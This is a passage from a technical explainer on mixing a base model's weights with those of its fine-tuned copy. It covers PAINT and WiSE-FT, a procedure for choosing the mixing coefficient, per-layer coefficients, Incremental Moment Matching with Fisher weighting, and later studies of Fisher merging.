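Fine-tuning lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost 15 points for ViT-B/32 and by less than 3 for ViT-L/14. Mixing therefore recovers more accuracy in the smaller model, though the larger one is still left with a smaller loss. The best α also rises with model size, as the quadratic model predicts when forgetting shrinks relative to the gain on the new task.

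Ilharco and colleagues suggest that larger networks need to change less to fit new data. They found that in larger networks, the base and fine-tuned models had more similar weights and computed more similar features. Mixing worked less well for ResNets, an older convolutional design, than for vision transformers of similar size, though larger ResNets did better than smaller ones.

#### Comparison with gentler training

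Stopping fine-tuning early, lowering the learning rate, or penalizing distance from the original weights (an L2 penalty) can also reduce forgetting. Ilharco and colleagues plotted old-task accuracy against new-task accuracy for many such runs, and found that mixing one base model with one fine-tuned model at different values of α recovered the same trade-offs. Mixing takes less compute, since each α needs only another evaluation, while each alternative setting needs another training run. Mixing compared more favorably on shifted versions of ImageNet, where Wortsman and colleagues matched its best curve only with other ways of averaging weights.

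The penalty method EWC gave a slightly better trade-off than any mix on digits and satellite images, but did worse on scenes. It also needs data from the base model's training to measure how important each weight is. OpenAI's training data for CLIP is private, so this comparison used an open reproduction. Learning without forgetting, which penalises changes in the network's outputs instead of its weights, was no better than mixing on any of the three tasks. Mixing the resulting model with the base model improved it further.

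Another option is to keep training on the original data while learning the new task. For a model pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, this was no better than mixing. CLIP's original training loss works best with very large batches, about 32,000 pairs in this case, and a single machine could handle only 1,024. ImageNet accuracy dropped even when the new task had no weight in the loss. For a small model that had always used batches of 512, training on old and new data together beat mixing, but the small model was much worse overall.

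Retraining from scratch with the new data included also worked well, with only a slight loss on ImageNet. For ViT-L/14, it would take about 10,000 times as much computation as PAINT.

#### Several new tasks

Several tasks can be added in three ways, and the choice depends mainly on when the data are available. Joint patching pools the data and fine-tunes once before mixing. Sequential patching fine-tunes and mixes for one task, then uses the result as the base model for the next. Parallel patching fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model for each task, then mixes all the copies with the base model.

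Ilharco and colleagues tried all three on the nine tasks. They scored each model by the mean of its ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the new tasks.

- Joint patching did best. With ViT-L/14 it came within 0.5 points of using ten specialised models and beat the base model by 15.8 points. A jointly patched ViT-B/32 even beat the unpatched ViT-L/14 by 6.1 points, although ViT-L/14 needs twelve times as much computation per image.
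- Sequential patching raised the ViT-B/32 score by 11 points. Fine-tuning on the same tasks in sequence without mixing lowered it by 4.6 points, so the mixing step turned a loss into a gain, though it did not prevent forgetting completely.
- Parallel patching did worst but still improved on the base model.

The search for coefficients may explain part of the weakness of parallel patching. It covered only the line from the base model to the plain average of the nine fine-tuned copies, so no copy could have a share above one ninth. In the single-task sweep with ViT-L/14, a share of 0.1 gave only 47.0% on the road-distance task, against 86.4% for the fine-tuned model. But letting an optimiser choose a separate coefficient for each task added only 0.3 to 0.4 points on average, so the copies' changes probably also interfere with one another.

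#### New skills beyond the training labels

Ilharco and colleagues tested whether a mixed model learns the new task only narrowly. They split each of the nine datasets into two groups of labels and applied PAINT to one group. Accuracy on the other group rose in every case, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. They also took pairs of related datasets, such as handwritten digits and house numbers, and applied PAINT to the first of each pair. Accuracy on the second rose in seven of eight pairs and fell by 1.3 points in the other, which paired two sets of overhead images.

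A more practical test dealt with misleading text. CLIP may call a cat a dog if a note on the cat reads "dog". The researchers digitally added wrong labels to scene photographs, applied PAINT, and tested the result on 110 real photographs of objects with sticky notes. Accuracy rose by 41 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one. In both experiments, they chose α without looking at the data on which the extra gain appeared.

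### A procedure

The two studies suggest a way of choosing α that works for most uses.

1. Choose at least one test of the old skills that matter. This is the stand-in for the old task.
2. Decide how much accuracy on it you can afford to lose, before looking at any results.
3. Test mixes at steps of 0.05 or 0.1 on validation data for both tasks.
4. Among the mixes within the limit, take the one with the highest new-task accuracy. If several are nearly equal, take the smallest α.
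5. Test the chosen mix on fresh data for both tasks, and on an old skill that played no part in the choice.

Ilharco and colleagues tried a range of mixing coefficients for ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on traffic signs, and their results show why the last step matters. The extra old task is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs with ten labels such as "ship" and "frog".

| α | Traffic signs (%) | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
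|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.6 | 75.5 | 95.7 |
| 0.10 | 65.6 | 75.6 | 95.8 |
| 0.20 | 83.3 | 75.6 | 95.6 |
| 0.30 | 93.6 | 75.5 | 94.9 |
| 0.40 | 97.0 | 75.5 | 94.0 |
| 0.50 | 98.4 | 75.3 | 92.5 |
| 0.60 | 98.9 | 75.1 | 89.8 |
| 0.75 | 99.2 | 74.6 | 84.1 |
| 0.80 | 99.2 | 74.4 | 81.9 |
| 1 | 99.3 | 73.1 | 71.5 |

Suppose ImageNet is the stand-in and the limit is a loss of one point, so its accuracy must stay at 74.5% or above. The largest α in the table that qualifies is 0.75, which gives 99.2% accuracy on traffic signs. At the same α, however, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 11.6 points.

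If the same one-point limit applies to CIFAR-10, α drops to 0.30 and traffic-sign accuracy to 93.6%. Allowing a two-point loss on CIFAR-10 raises α to 0.40 and traffic-sign accuracy to 97.0%. Many users would accept the looser limit for this 3.4-point gain. Because CIFAR-10 has now influenced the choice of α, the final check needs yet another task that the original network could already do.

The tie-breaking rule in step 4 would have helped even with ImageNet alone. Traffic-sign accuracy rises by only 0.8 points between α = 0.50 and 0.75. A user who treats that as a tie would choose 0.50 and lose 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 instead of 11.6.

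#### How much data the choice needs

A one-point limit on the loss is of little use if the measurement error is also about a point. If two models are tested on the same n examples, and exactly one of them is right on a fraction d of those examples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(d/n). With d = 5% and n = 500, the standard error is one point, so a measured loss of one point could easily be due to chance. It falls to half a point with 2,000 examples and to about 0.2 points with 10,000.

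Choosing the largest α that passes also tends to favour mixes that scored well on the validation set by chance. Choosing a slightly smaller α allows for this.

Some developers choose α without fresh data. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), a company's paper on a clothing-search model, chose it on the same benchmarks it used to report results, picking the value whose smallest margin over two baseline models was largest. It argues that a single number chosen between two fixed networks is unlikely to overfit much. This is reasonable when one mix is far ahead of the rest, but not when margins are a few tenths of a point. More data from the same benchmarks also wouldn't reveal a loss like the one on CIFAR-10.

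Knowing what the selection rule optimises matters more than which rule is used. PAINT's rule maximises the average, so it would trade three points on the old task for four on the new one. A fixed limit would rule out that trade, and the minimum-margin rule protects whichever benchmark is doing worst.

### How far to trust a stand-in

A general-purpose model has too many old skills to test them all, so Ilharco and colleagues checked whether it matters which old dataset is used to choose α. They found the best α for each of five datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 and STL-10), then measured how much average accuracy on the old and new tasks dropped when they used that α for each of the other four. The drop was at most 0.5 points in 19 of the 20 combinations and 1.3 points in the other, which was between CIFAR-100 and STL-10.

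These figures are reassuring, but they average old and new accuracy, and they average over new tasks. A gain on the new task can then hide a loss on the old one, and eight harmless tasks can hide a harmful one. The sweeps for the separate tasks with ViT-L/14 look less even. At α = 0.65, the best overall value with ImageNet as the stand-in, the losses relative to the base model were:

| New task | Loss on ImageNet (points) | Loss on CIFAR-10 (points) |
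|---|---|---|
| Overhead images (RESISC45) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Scenes | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Textures | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Road distances | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Car models | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| House numbers | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Traffic signs | 0.5 | 7.4 |

ImageNet was a fair guide for most of the new tasks, but it was badly misleading for traffic signs, because the loss on ImageNet was one of the smallest. One possible reason is that CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and blurred, like many cropped pictures of signs and house numbers. Fine-tuning on them may change how the network processes all small, blurred images while leaving its handling of sharp photographs almost intact.

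If that guess is right, a good stand-in should include old skills whose inputs resemble the new task's data, because fine-tuning is most likely to disturb the features they share. It should also include a skill whose inputs are unlike the new data. Two or three small, varied tests probably protect a model better than a single large test, provided each has enough examples to measure the tolerated loss.

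### More than one coefficient

A single α applies the same mix to every layer, which can lead to a higher total loss than using separate coefficients. In the two-weight example with losses u² and (u + v − 1)², the fine-tuned model is at (0.5, 0.5) and the best single α gives a total loss of 0.2. With a separate coefficient for each weight, 0.5 for u and 1 for v, the mix is at (0.25, 0.5) and the total loss is 0.125. This mix still can't reach the joint solution at (0, 1), which would need a coefficient of 2 for v.

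In a real network, the natural unit is a layer. The mixing formula then applies to each layer i with its own α_i:

θ_i = (1−α_i)·θ0_i + α_i·θ1_i

With 24 layers and eleven possible values for each, there are 11²⁴ combinations, too many to test. *RoFt-Mol* (2025), a paper on networks that predict molecular properties, instead learns the α_i by gradient descent on the validation loss. LiNeS makes the coefficient a linear function of the layer's depth, so there are only a few numbers to choose.

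*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) gives the best recent evidence that finer control can beat one tuned α. Its method, MonoSoup, splits the change that fine-tuning made to each layer into parts and rescales them separately, without using any data. MonoSoup alone improved a fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 both on the data it was tuned for and on five shifted test sets. Mixing the rescaled model with the base model at different values of α then gave a better trade-off curve than plain WiSE-FT or LiNeS on every dataset tested. The comparison covers the whole range of α, so a badly chosen value for plain mixing can't explain the improvement. But the reported combination used one small CLIP model, and smaller models have more forgetting to repair. The datasets also shared their labels, so the result is weak evidence about keeping unrelated skills.

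Fitting more coefficients also requires more data. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) fits a separate coefficient to each of 499 tensors (the blocks of weights that make up a network), starting them all at 0.5, with two or three fitting examples per coefficient. For comparison, the researchers also fitted a coefficient to every single weight, which gave about 100,000 coefficients per example. This version reached a lower loss on the fitting examples than either of the networks being mixed, but it found the right item first 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points less often than the version with 499 coefficients. Both networks were trained on a sequence of tasks, one with a penalty against forgetting and one without, so neither was a base model. The overfitting problem would be the same with a base model.

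It makes sense to tune a single α first and try a separate coefficient for each layer only if the merged model falls clearly short of the two specialists. A fair comparison uses the same validation data to tune both methods and fresh examples to test them, because having more coefficients makes it easier to overfit the validation set.

α could also depend on the input, with more of the base model for a sketch and more of the fine-tuned model for a photograph. Doing this with weights means building a new network for each input or batch. Doing it with outputs means running both networks every time. The possible gain is also smaller than it seems. Where the mix behaves like an average of the two models' raw scores, it already leans towards the more confident one, and in the CLIP experiments that was usually the model better suited to the picture.

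## Weighting each weight by its importance: Incremental Moment Matching

Suppose a network has two weights, which are (0, 0) in the base model and (1, 1) in the fine-tuned model. The old-task loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second, and the new-task loss has curvatures of 1 and 10. Each task's loss is the sum over the two weights of half the curvature times the squared distance from the weight's value in that task's model.

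| Weights | Old-task loss | New-task loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (0, 0) | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned model (1, 1) | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Halfway mix (0.5, 0.5) | 1.375 | 1.375 | 2.75 |
| Weighted by curvature (0.09, 0.91) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

No point on the straight line does better than the halfway mix, because a single α moves both weights by the same amount. But the old task depends mostly on the first weight and the new task mostly on the second. Keeping the first weight near its old value and moving the second nearly all the way to its new value cuts the total loss to a third of the halfway mix's.

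The last row of the table minimises the total loss for each weight separately. If a weight is w0 in the base model and w1 in the fine-tuned model, with curvature a for the old task and b for the new, it contributes ½a(w − w0)² + ½b(w − w1)² to the total. This is lowest at

w = (a·w0 + b·w1) / (a + b)

Each weight therefore has its own mixing coefficient, b/(a + b), which is 1/11 for the first weight and 10/11 for the second. *AlphaWiSE* fitted a coefficient for every weight and overfitted. Incremental Moment Matching computes the coefficients from the curvatures instead of fitting them.

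The advantage disappears if both tasks depend on the same weights. If both tasks had curvatures of 10 and 1, every coefficient would be 1/2, and the weighted average would be the halfway mix, with a total loss of 2.75. Whenever b/a is the same for every weight, weighting by curvature is the same as choosing a single α.

### A Gaussian for each task

Lee and colleagues used probability theory to derive a plain average, which they called mean-IMM, and a weighted average, which they called mode-IMM. They start from the posterior, a probability distribution over all possible lists of weights. It is higher for weights that explain a task's training data better.

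If no weights are favoured in advance (a flat prior), the logarithm of the posterior is minus the loss summed over the training examples, plus a constant. Where the loss is quadratic, the posterior is a Gaussian with one dimension per weight. Its mean is the trained network's weights, and its precision (inverse covariance) is the Hessian of the summed loss. The Gaussian is narrow along weights on which the task depends strongly and wide along those that hardly matter.

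Each task has its own Gaussian, q_old with mean θ0 and q_new with mean θ1. IMM replaces them with a single Gaussian q and uses its mean as the merged network's weights.

#### Mean-IMM

Mean-IMM chooses q to minimise

(1−α)·KL(q_old ‖ q) + α·KL(q_new ‖ q)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the second distribution describes samples from the first. Between two Gaussians, the only part of KL(q_old ‖ q) that depends on the mean μ of q is ½(μ − θ0)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − θ0), where Σ is the covariance of q. The other divergence has the same form with θ1. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

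Σ⁻¹·[(1−α)(μ − θ0) + α(μ − θ1)] = 0

so μ = (1−α)·θ0 + α·θ1, which is the ordinary mixing formula. The covariances of the two tasks have dropped out, so mean-IMM doesn't need to know which weights matter.

This derivation holds for any two Gaussians, however far apart, so it gives no reason to expect the average network to work. For example, if a weight has a mean of 0 for one task and 1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both, then at α = 0.5, q has a mean of 0.5. That is five of those standard deviations from either task's best value. The standard deviation of q grows to 0.51 to cover both peaks. The case for plain averaging has to come from the shape of the loss, as in the earlier sections.

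#### Mode-IMM

Mode-IMM adds up the logarithms of the two Gaussians, with shares 1−α and α, and looks for the highest point (the mode) of the result. Each logarithm is a downward parabola, so the sum is one too. If P0 and P1 are the inverse covariances, its peak is at

θ = [(1−α)·P0 + α·P1]⁻¹ · [(1−α)·P0·θ0 + α·P1·θ1]

This is the curvature-weighted average from the two-weight example, with α as an extra control over the balance between the tasks.

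Lee and colleagues estimate P0 and P1 with the Fisher information. The calculation for one task is:

1. Run a training example through the trained network.
2. Draw a label at random, using the probabilities that the network itself assigns.
3. Compute the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to every weight.
4. Square each gradient, and average the squares over many examples.

A weight with a large average squared gradient strongly affects the predictions. In full, the Fisher information is a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. For the digit network with 1,917,610 weights, that makes about 3.7 trillion entries. Lee and colleagues keep only the diagonal, one number F per weight, so the formula for each weight becomes

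θ = [(1−α)·F0·θ0 + α·F1·θ1] / [(1−α)·F0 + α·F1]

If F0 and F1 are both near zero, this divides zero by zero, so they add a small constant to the denominator.

Keeping only the diagonal can move the merged weights away from the joint solution. In the earlier example with losses of u² and (u + v − 1)², the full matrices give the joint solution, (0, 1), at α = 0.5. The diagonals alone give (0.25, 0.5), the same point as the earlier mix with a separate coefficient for each weight. The new-task loss depends on the sum of u and v, so lowering one can make up for raising the other, but only the off-diagonal entries represent this interaction.

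### A mixture or a product?

Lee and colleagues describe mode-IMM as an approximate search for the peak of a mixture of the two Gaussians, which is the weighted sum (1−α)·q_old + α·q_new. But they maximise a weighted sum of the Gaussians' logarithms, which is the logarithm of the product q_old^(1−α) · q_new^α, not of the mixture. Their formula gives the exact peak of this product.

Suppose the means are 0 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.1. An equal mixture then has one peak almost exactly at 0, another almost exactly at 1, and practically nothing at 0.5, so finding its highest point would return one of the original networks. The product has a single peak, at 0.5. The product fits the aim of merging better because it favours weights that suit both tasks, rather than either one.

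Lee and colleagues cite a theorem by Ray and Lindsay to connect the formula with the mixture. Every peak of the mixture lies on the curve that the mode-IMM formula traces as α goes from 0 to 1, but most points on the curve aren't peaks. In the one-weight example the curve is the whole interval between 0 and 1, so the theorem hardly narrows the search. The α that belongs to a peak also depends on where the peak is, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix, so the formula can't locate the peak directly.

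Bayes' rule supports the formula better. If the two datasets are independent once the weights are known, the posterior given both is proportional to

p(θ | old data) · p(θ | new data) / p(θ)

With a flat prior p(θ), this is the product of the two posteriors. Setting α = 0.5 takes the square root of that product, which doesn't move the peak. Matena and Raffel (2021) use this argument in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* to reach the same formula. They also show that plain averaging is the special case in which every weight is equally important to every task.

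The argument requires each Gaussian to describe only its own task. But fine-tuning starts from θ0, and any penalty for leaving θ0 keeps the weights closer to it. The fine-tuned model therefore already contains some information about the old task, and merging counts that information again. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their experiments show its effect on the best α.

### Three ways to make the path convex-like

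Neither average works if a barrier separates the two networks, so Lee and colleagues use three techniques during training to prevent this.

Weight-transfer means starting the new task's training from the old task's weights. This is ordinary fine-tuning, but in 2017 it was one option among several. The Incremental Moment Matching paper took the idea from the straight paths studied by Goodfellow and colleagues, and tested it on 18,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, split at random into three sets of 6,000. A network was trained on the three sets in turn, each time starting from the weights the previous set had produced. The paper then measured the loss on the plane through the three resulting networks.

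For each set, the loss was nearly convex on this plane, and the equal average of the three networks did better than any of them. When the second network didn't start from the first, a barrier of high loss separated the two. The paper's appendix reports that on handwritten digits, IMM without weight-transfer "does not work at all". But the three sets of photographs were samples of a single task, so the demonstration shows little about tasks that conflict.

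L2-transfer adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the squared distance from the old weights. Other methods use a large λ to keep the new network close to the old one. Lee and colleagues use a small λ and hope that it will make the loss between the two networks more convex, by analogy with convex optimisation, where such a penalty makes a convex function strictly convex. The analogy is loose because the losses that matter for the merged network don't include the penalty, so their shape doesn't change. L2-transfer can therefore help only by leading training to a better θ1.

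Drop-transfer is a version of dropout in which a unit that is switched off goes back to its old weights instead of to zero. The other units use

(θ1 − p·θ0) / (1 − p)

where p is the share of units switched off. With p = 0.5, an old weight of 0.2 and a current weight of 0.3, the network uses either 0.2 or 0.4, which average 0.3. Training therefore favours weights that still work when a random half of the units have returned to their old values. This is closer to what mixing requires than a penalty on distance.

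In support, Lee and colleagues tested ordinary dropout on digits. They took two random samples of a network's weights from the dropout distribution and averaged them. The average scored 97.4% when the network had been trained with dropout and 75.7% when it had not.

### The original experiments

#### Digits in two halves

In the disjoint MNIST experiment, a network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. It had one output layer for all ten digits, so it also had to tell old digits from new ones. With plain training, it scored 47.7%, because training on the second half greatly lowered the output scores for the old digits. It scored 71.3% when training stopped after a twentieth of a pass through the second half.

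The table gives accuracy on all ten digits, averaged over ten runs. Every version uses weight-transfer. The brackets contain the tuned α, the second network's share in the mix.

| Added technique | Mean-IMM, α = 0.5 | Mean-IMM, tuned | Mode-IMM, α = 0.5 | Mode-IMM, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.45 | 91.92 (0.55) | 91.49 | 92.02 (0.45) |
| L2-transfer | 78.34 | 92.62 (0.60) | 92.52 | 92.73 (0.45) |
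| Drop-transfer | 80.75 | 92.64 (0.60) | 93.35 | 93.35 (0.50) |
| Both | 66.10 | 93.97 (0.75) | 93.97 | 94.12 (0.45) |

Most of the improvement over plain training comes from averaging itself, and the Fisher information adds only 0.1 to 0.7 points once α is tuned. But it makes accuracy much less sensitive to the choice of α. With both techniques added, plain averaging at α = 0.5 falls to 66.10%, while the Fisher-weighted average stays at 93.97%.

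Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to counting the old task twice. The techniques already tie the second network to the first, so an equal average gives the new task too little influence, and the best α rises to 0.75. With Fisher weighting, the weights that matter mainly to the new task still stay near their new values.

They also point out that the diagonal may not identify the most important weights. In this experiment, those are the biases of the output layer (constants added to each digit's score), which aren't guaranteed to have the highest Fisher values.

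#### Shuffled digits

In the shuffled MNIST experiment, a network learned all ten digits three times. The first task used normal pictures, and the second and third each used a different fixed scrambling of the pixels. α is the share of the mix given to the network from the third task, and the networks from the first two tasks split the rest equally.

| Added technique | Mean-IMM, α = 0.33 | Mean-IMM, tuned | Mode-IMM, α = 0.33 | Mode-IMM, tuned |
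|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.23 | 95.02 (0.55) | 98.02 | 98.08 (0.60) |
| L2-transfer | 90.38 | 95.93 (0.65) | 98.16 | 98.30 (0.60) |
| Drop-transfer | 90.79 | 96.49 (0.65) | 97.80 | 97.95 (0.55) |
| Both | 89.51 | 97.36 (0.90) | 97.83 | 97.92 (0.50) |

Plain averaging did not help here. Its tuned score of 95.02% is no better than the roughly 95.5% that Lee and colleagues quote from earlier work for plain training with dropout. L2-transfer and drop-transfer together reached 97.61% without averaging, and 97.36% with plain averaging at a slightly different dropout rate. At α = 0.90, the merged network is also close to the third network alone.

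Fisher weighting was about three points better than plain averaging, for much the same reason as in the two-weight example. Many pixels near the edge of a digit picture are always black, so the weights attached to them never affect the output and their Fisher values are zero. Scrambling moves these pixels to different places in each task, so each task leaves different weights free for the others.

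#### From ImageNet to birds

The third experiment used AlexNet, an early image classifier, with ImageNet as the old task and classifying 200 bird species as the new one. Lee and colleagues merged two networks. The first was the ImageNet network with an added output layer for birds, the only part they had trained on the new task. The second was trained with learning without forgetting, a method that already protects the old task, so the merge was not between a plain base model and its fine-tuned copy.

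| Merged network | ImageNet (%) | Birds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-IMM, α = 0.5 | 56.20 | 56.73 |
| Mean-IMM, α = 0.8 | 55.08 | 59.08 |
| Mode-IMM, α = 0.99 | 55.10 | 59.12 |

The best earlier result was about 55.1% on ImageNet and just under 58% on birds, so merging improved accuracy by about a percentage point on one task or the other. Fisher weighting was not clearly better than plain averaging, and it needed α = 0.99 to reach the same balance between the tasks.

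Lee and colleagues attribute the extreme α to the different scales of the two Fisher matrices. If the old task's values are about a hundred times larger, α = 0.5 leaves nearly every weight at its old value. Such differences arise easily because gradients shrink as a network becomes more confident. When Lee and colleagues corrected for scale and replotted the results, mode-IMM performed much like mean-IMM. In practice, one could divide each task's Fisher values by their average before choosing α.

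The output layer for birds caused another problem. The old task's loss doesn't depend on this layer, so the layer's Fisher values for that task are zero, and the formula copies it unchanged from the second network. The copied layer worked badly with a mixed body, so they used a rescaled plain average for that layer.

The last experiment used 46 days of video from three people wearing Google Glass. Mode-IMM beat mean-IMM at recognising activities (54.1% against 52.7%) and sub-locations (75.8% against 73.8%), but mean-IMM was slightly better at recognising locations (77.6% against 77.1%).

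The tuned scores in these experiments show what a good α can achieve, but a user may not find one as good. Lee and colleagues adjusted the coefficients by hand and describe the results as a kind of oracle performance, since it is hard to define a validation set when the old data are supposed to be gone.

### What others found

A NeurIPS 2017 reviewer of the paper by Lee and colleagues objected that its tasks were too closely related, since they shared either their inputs or their labels to some degree, and suggested harder sequences, such as different Atari games. The reviewer also criticised the paper for stating outside its main text that IMM depends on weight-transfer, which may be a poor starting point when the tasks are very different. The review added that a network can avoid forgetting by hardly learning anything new.

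#### Ten tasks in a row

De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, compared eleven methods on long sequences of tasks, with a separate output layer for each task. They gave every network an equal share in the IMM average because they found no guidance in the original paper on choosing the shares. The table gives average accuracy in percent after the last task. PackNet, which reserves part of the network's weights for each task, was the best method overall.

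| Sequence | Mean-IMM | Mode-IMM | PackNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, ten tasks of 20 classes | 26.4 | 36.9 | 49.1 |
| iNaturalist, ten groups of species (best of three orders) | 49.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |
| Eight different datasets, from flowers to house numbers | 31.4 | 34.5 | 64.9 |

Fisher weighting beat plain averaging in every comparison, including those with other network sizes and task orders. The gap of 10.5 points on Tiny ImageNet is much larger than any in the original paper with a tuned α. A likely reason is the number of tasks. Plain averaging over ten successive networks keeps only a tenth of a change made to a weight during the tenth round of training. Fisher weighting can keep nearly all of that change if the weight matters only to the tenth task.

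Mode-IMM was still not competitive on Tiny ImageNet, where training on all the tasks together gave 55.7%. It did best on iNaturalist, where it came second to PackNet. On the eight different datasets, it was only three points better than plain averaging and 30 points behind PackNet. This result is consistent with the reviewer's doubts about unrelated tasks.

The survey's forgetting scores don't count much of the accuracy lost to merging, because that loss affects the new task immediately. The survey's figures for Tiny ImageNet imply that mode-IMM averaged roughly 38% accuracy just after learning a task, against roughly 48% for plain fine-tuning. Between then and the end of the sequence, mode-IMM lost only about one point, whereas plain fine-tuning lost about 27.

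*Ternary Feature Masks* (2020) reports the same pattern for ImageNet split at random into ten tasks. Mode-IMM forgot almost nothing, but its accuracy was 68.5% on the first task and between 51.7% and 55.5% on each of the others. Because the split was random, the tasks should be about equally hard, so the network probably learned the later ones less well. The paper recommends comparing such methods with a network frozen after its first task, which can't forget anything.

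#### Two tasks under strict rules

Pfülb and Gepperth (2019), in *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs*, used pairs of tasks, which is closer to mixing a base model with one fine-tuned model. They chose the network's size using only the first task, because a developer may not know the second task in advance. Some pairs split ten classes into five and five, and others into nine and one. The table gives the lowest accuracy across all splits of each kind.

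| Dataset | 5 + 5: mean-IMM | 5 + 5: mode-IMM | 9 + 1: mean-IMM | 9 + 1: mode-IMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 82 | 84 | 88 | 87 |
| Arabic digits | 82 | 91 | 92 | 91 |
| Devanagari letters | 67 | 73 | 85 | 85 |
| Clothing | 62 | 70 | 78 | 78 |
| House numbers | 50 | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 30 | 31 | 43 | 43 |

Fisher weighting gained one to nine points when the classes were divided equally, and nothing when the second task was a single class. The second result is hard to interpret because a network that never learned the tenth class could still score about 90%.

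IMM did better than the other methods they tested, including plain training, dropout and EWC, but they called it "unfeasible in practice" for two reasons. They couldn't work out the best α from the sizes of the two datasets, so finding it required old data that their rules didn't allow. Computing the Fisher matrices also took over four hours and eight gigabytes of memory, although they suspected that the software might be part of the reason. *Catastrophic forgetting* (2019), a related study, left out IMM because it needs old data to choose its parameters.

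The objection about old data matters less when mixing a base model with a fine-tuned one if old skills can be tested on substitute data, as in PAINT. Pfülb and Gepperth themselves suggest keeping a small sample of old data for this purpose, since small errors in α made little difference to the final accuracy.

The study calls its version of IMM "weight-transfer", but describes re-initialising the weights before the second task. If this means random weights, the two networks would not have shared a starting point, and the scores would understate what IMM can do.

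They also found that scrambled-pixel tasks caused no catastrophic forgetting in any method, even plain training. They tested only two tasks in a row, but the result weakens the evidence from the shuffled-digit experiment, where the original paper showed the clearest advantage for Fisher weighting.

### Fisher merging

Matena and Raffel applied the same formula to larger networks and called it Fisher merging. They merged an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet with versions of it fine-tuned on each of five other image datasets, following the WiSE-FT procedure. At the coefficient that gave the best average accuracy on the five datasets, ImageNet accuracy was about one point higher with Fisher merging than with plain averaging. This is the most direct evidence that importance weighting helps a mixed model stay accurate on its old task, but the gain is small.

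Their other tests had mixed results. When they merged five copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same task, Fisher merging clearly beat plain averaging on all three datasets. They also merged a language model fine-tuned to classify scientific text with one that had continued pretraining on text from the same field. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the scores over five runs.

| Dataset | Not merged | Plain average | Fisher merging |
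|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt (chemistry) | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 82.8 ± 0.4 | 83.1 ± 0.4 |
| ACL-ARC (citations) | 70.5 ± 3.2 | 72.5 ± 2.3 | 73.2 ± 1.7 |
| SciERC (computer science) | 81.0 ± 0.4 | 81.7 ± 0.5 | 81.3 ± 0.5 |

The two kinds of merging differ by less than one standard deviation on every dataset.

Estimating the Fisher diagonal from a set of examples takes about as much computation as training on them. In one test with BERT, Fisher merging took about a sixth of the computation of fine-tuning and about 46 times that of plain averaging. A small sample can be enough. In another test, the merged model scored 73.4% with Fisher values from the full training set and 72.7% with values from 256 examples, which still beat plain averaging.

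Step 2 of the calculation, drawing labels from the network's own predictions, also turned out to be unnecessary. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) reports that merging worked better with the correct labels from the training data. This version, called the empirical Fisher, takes less compute.

#### Importance from the optimiser

Adam, the most common training algorithm, already keeps a running average of squared gradients for every weight. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, tested whether this average could replace the Fisher diagonal. The two differ because Adam averages the gradients of a batch and then squares the result, while the Fisher calculation squares each example's gradient before averaging. Adam's average also includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights were different.

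The substitute worked in a test that merged eight copies of T5-Large, a language model with about 770 million weights. Each copy had been fine-tuned on a different dataset. Merging with Adam's record and merging with the real Fisher diagonal both clearly beat plain averaging. The Fisher values took about eight hours to compute, while Adam's record took less than a tenth of a second to load. Adam's record worked less well if the fine-tuning runs had been too short.

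The gain was much smaller in another test, where uncertainty-based gradient matching beat plain averaging only slightly on four copies of the text classifier RoBERTa. This method also uses the base model's Fisher values and is designed to combine several fine-tuned models. Given only one, its formula returns that model, so it can't be used to choose a mix between a base model and its fine-tuned copy.

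### Large models

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a full Fisher matrix is infeasible for a language model with billions of weights. The diagonal is feasible, but for a model with 7 billion weights it takes 28 gigabytes per task at four bytes a number. The survey also describes methods that measure importance from the covariance of a model's internal features. Unlike the diagonal, these methods partly account for how weights act together, and the survey suggests that they could merge some models better.

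Developers mostly use plain averages, as *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) found in the technical reports of several large models. They do so partly for convenience. Li and colleagues note that mergekit, the standard software for merging, doesn't offer Fisher merging because it doesn't support methods that need gradients or outside data. Developers also rarely publish the optimiser's records along with a model's weights.

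*Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) may offer a better reason. It used Adam's records to compare the curvature of language models fine-tuned separately on different data, and found that the models had remarkably similar curvature. The paper gives this as the reason plain averaging works so well. In the two-weight example too, weighting gains nothing when both tasks depend on the same weights in the same proportions. The paper's own merging method still uses curvature, but first removes part of each model's changes as noise.

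That comparison was between fine-tuned models. The curvature of the loss on a base model's old skills could differ more from the curvature on a new task, especially an unusual one, and weighting would then help more.

None of these studies compares importance weighting with a plain average for mixing a language model with billions of weights and its fine-tuned copy, so we don't know whether importance weighting is better in that case. The clear gains come from small networks, long sequences of tasks and merging eight copies of T5-Large. The one direct test on a base model showed a gain of about a point on images.

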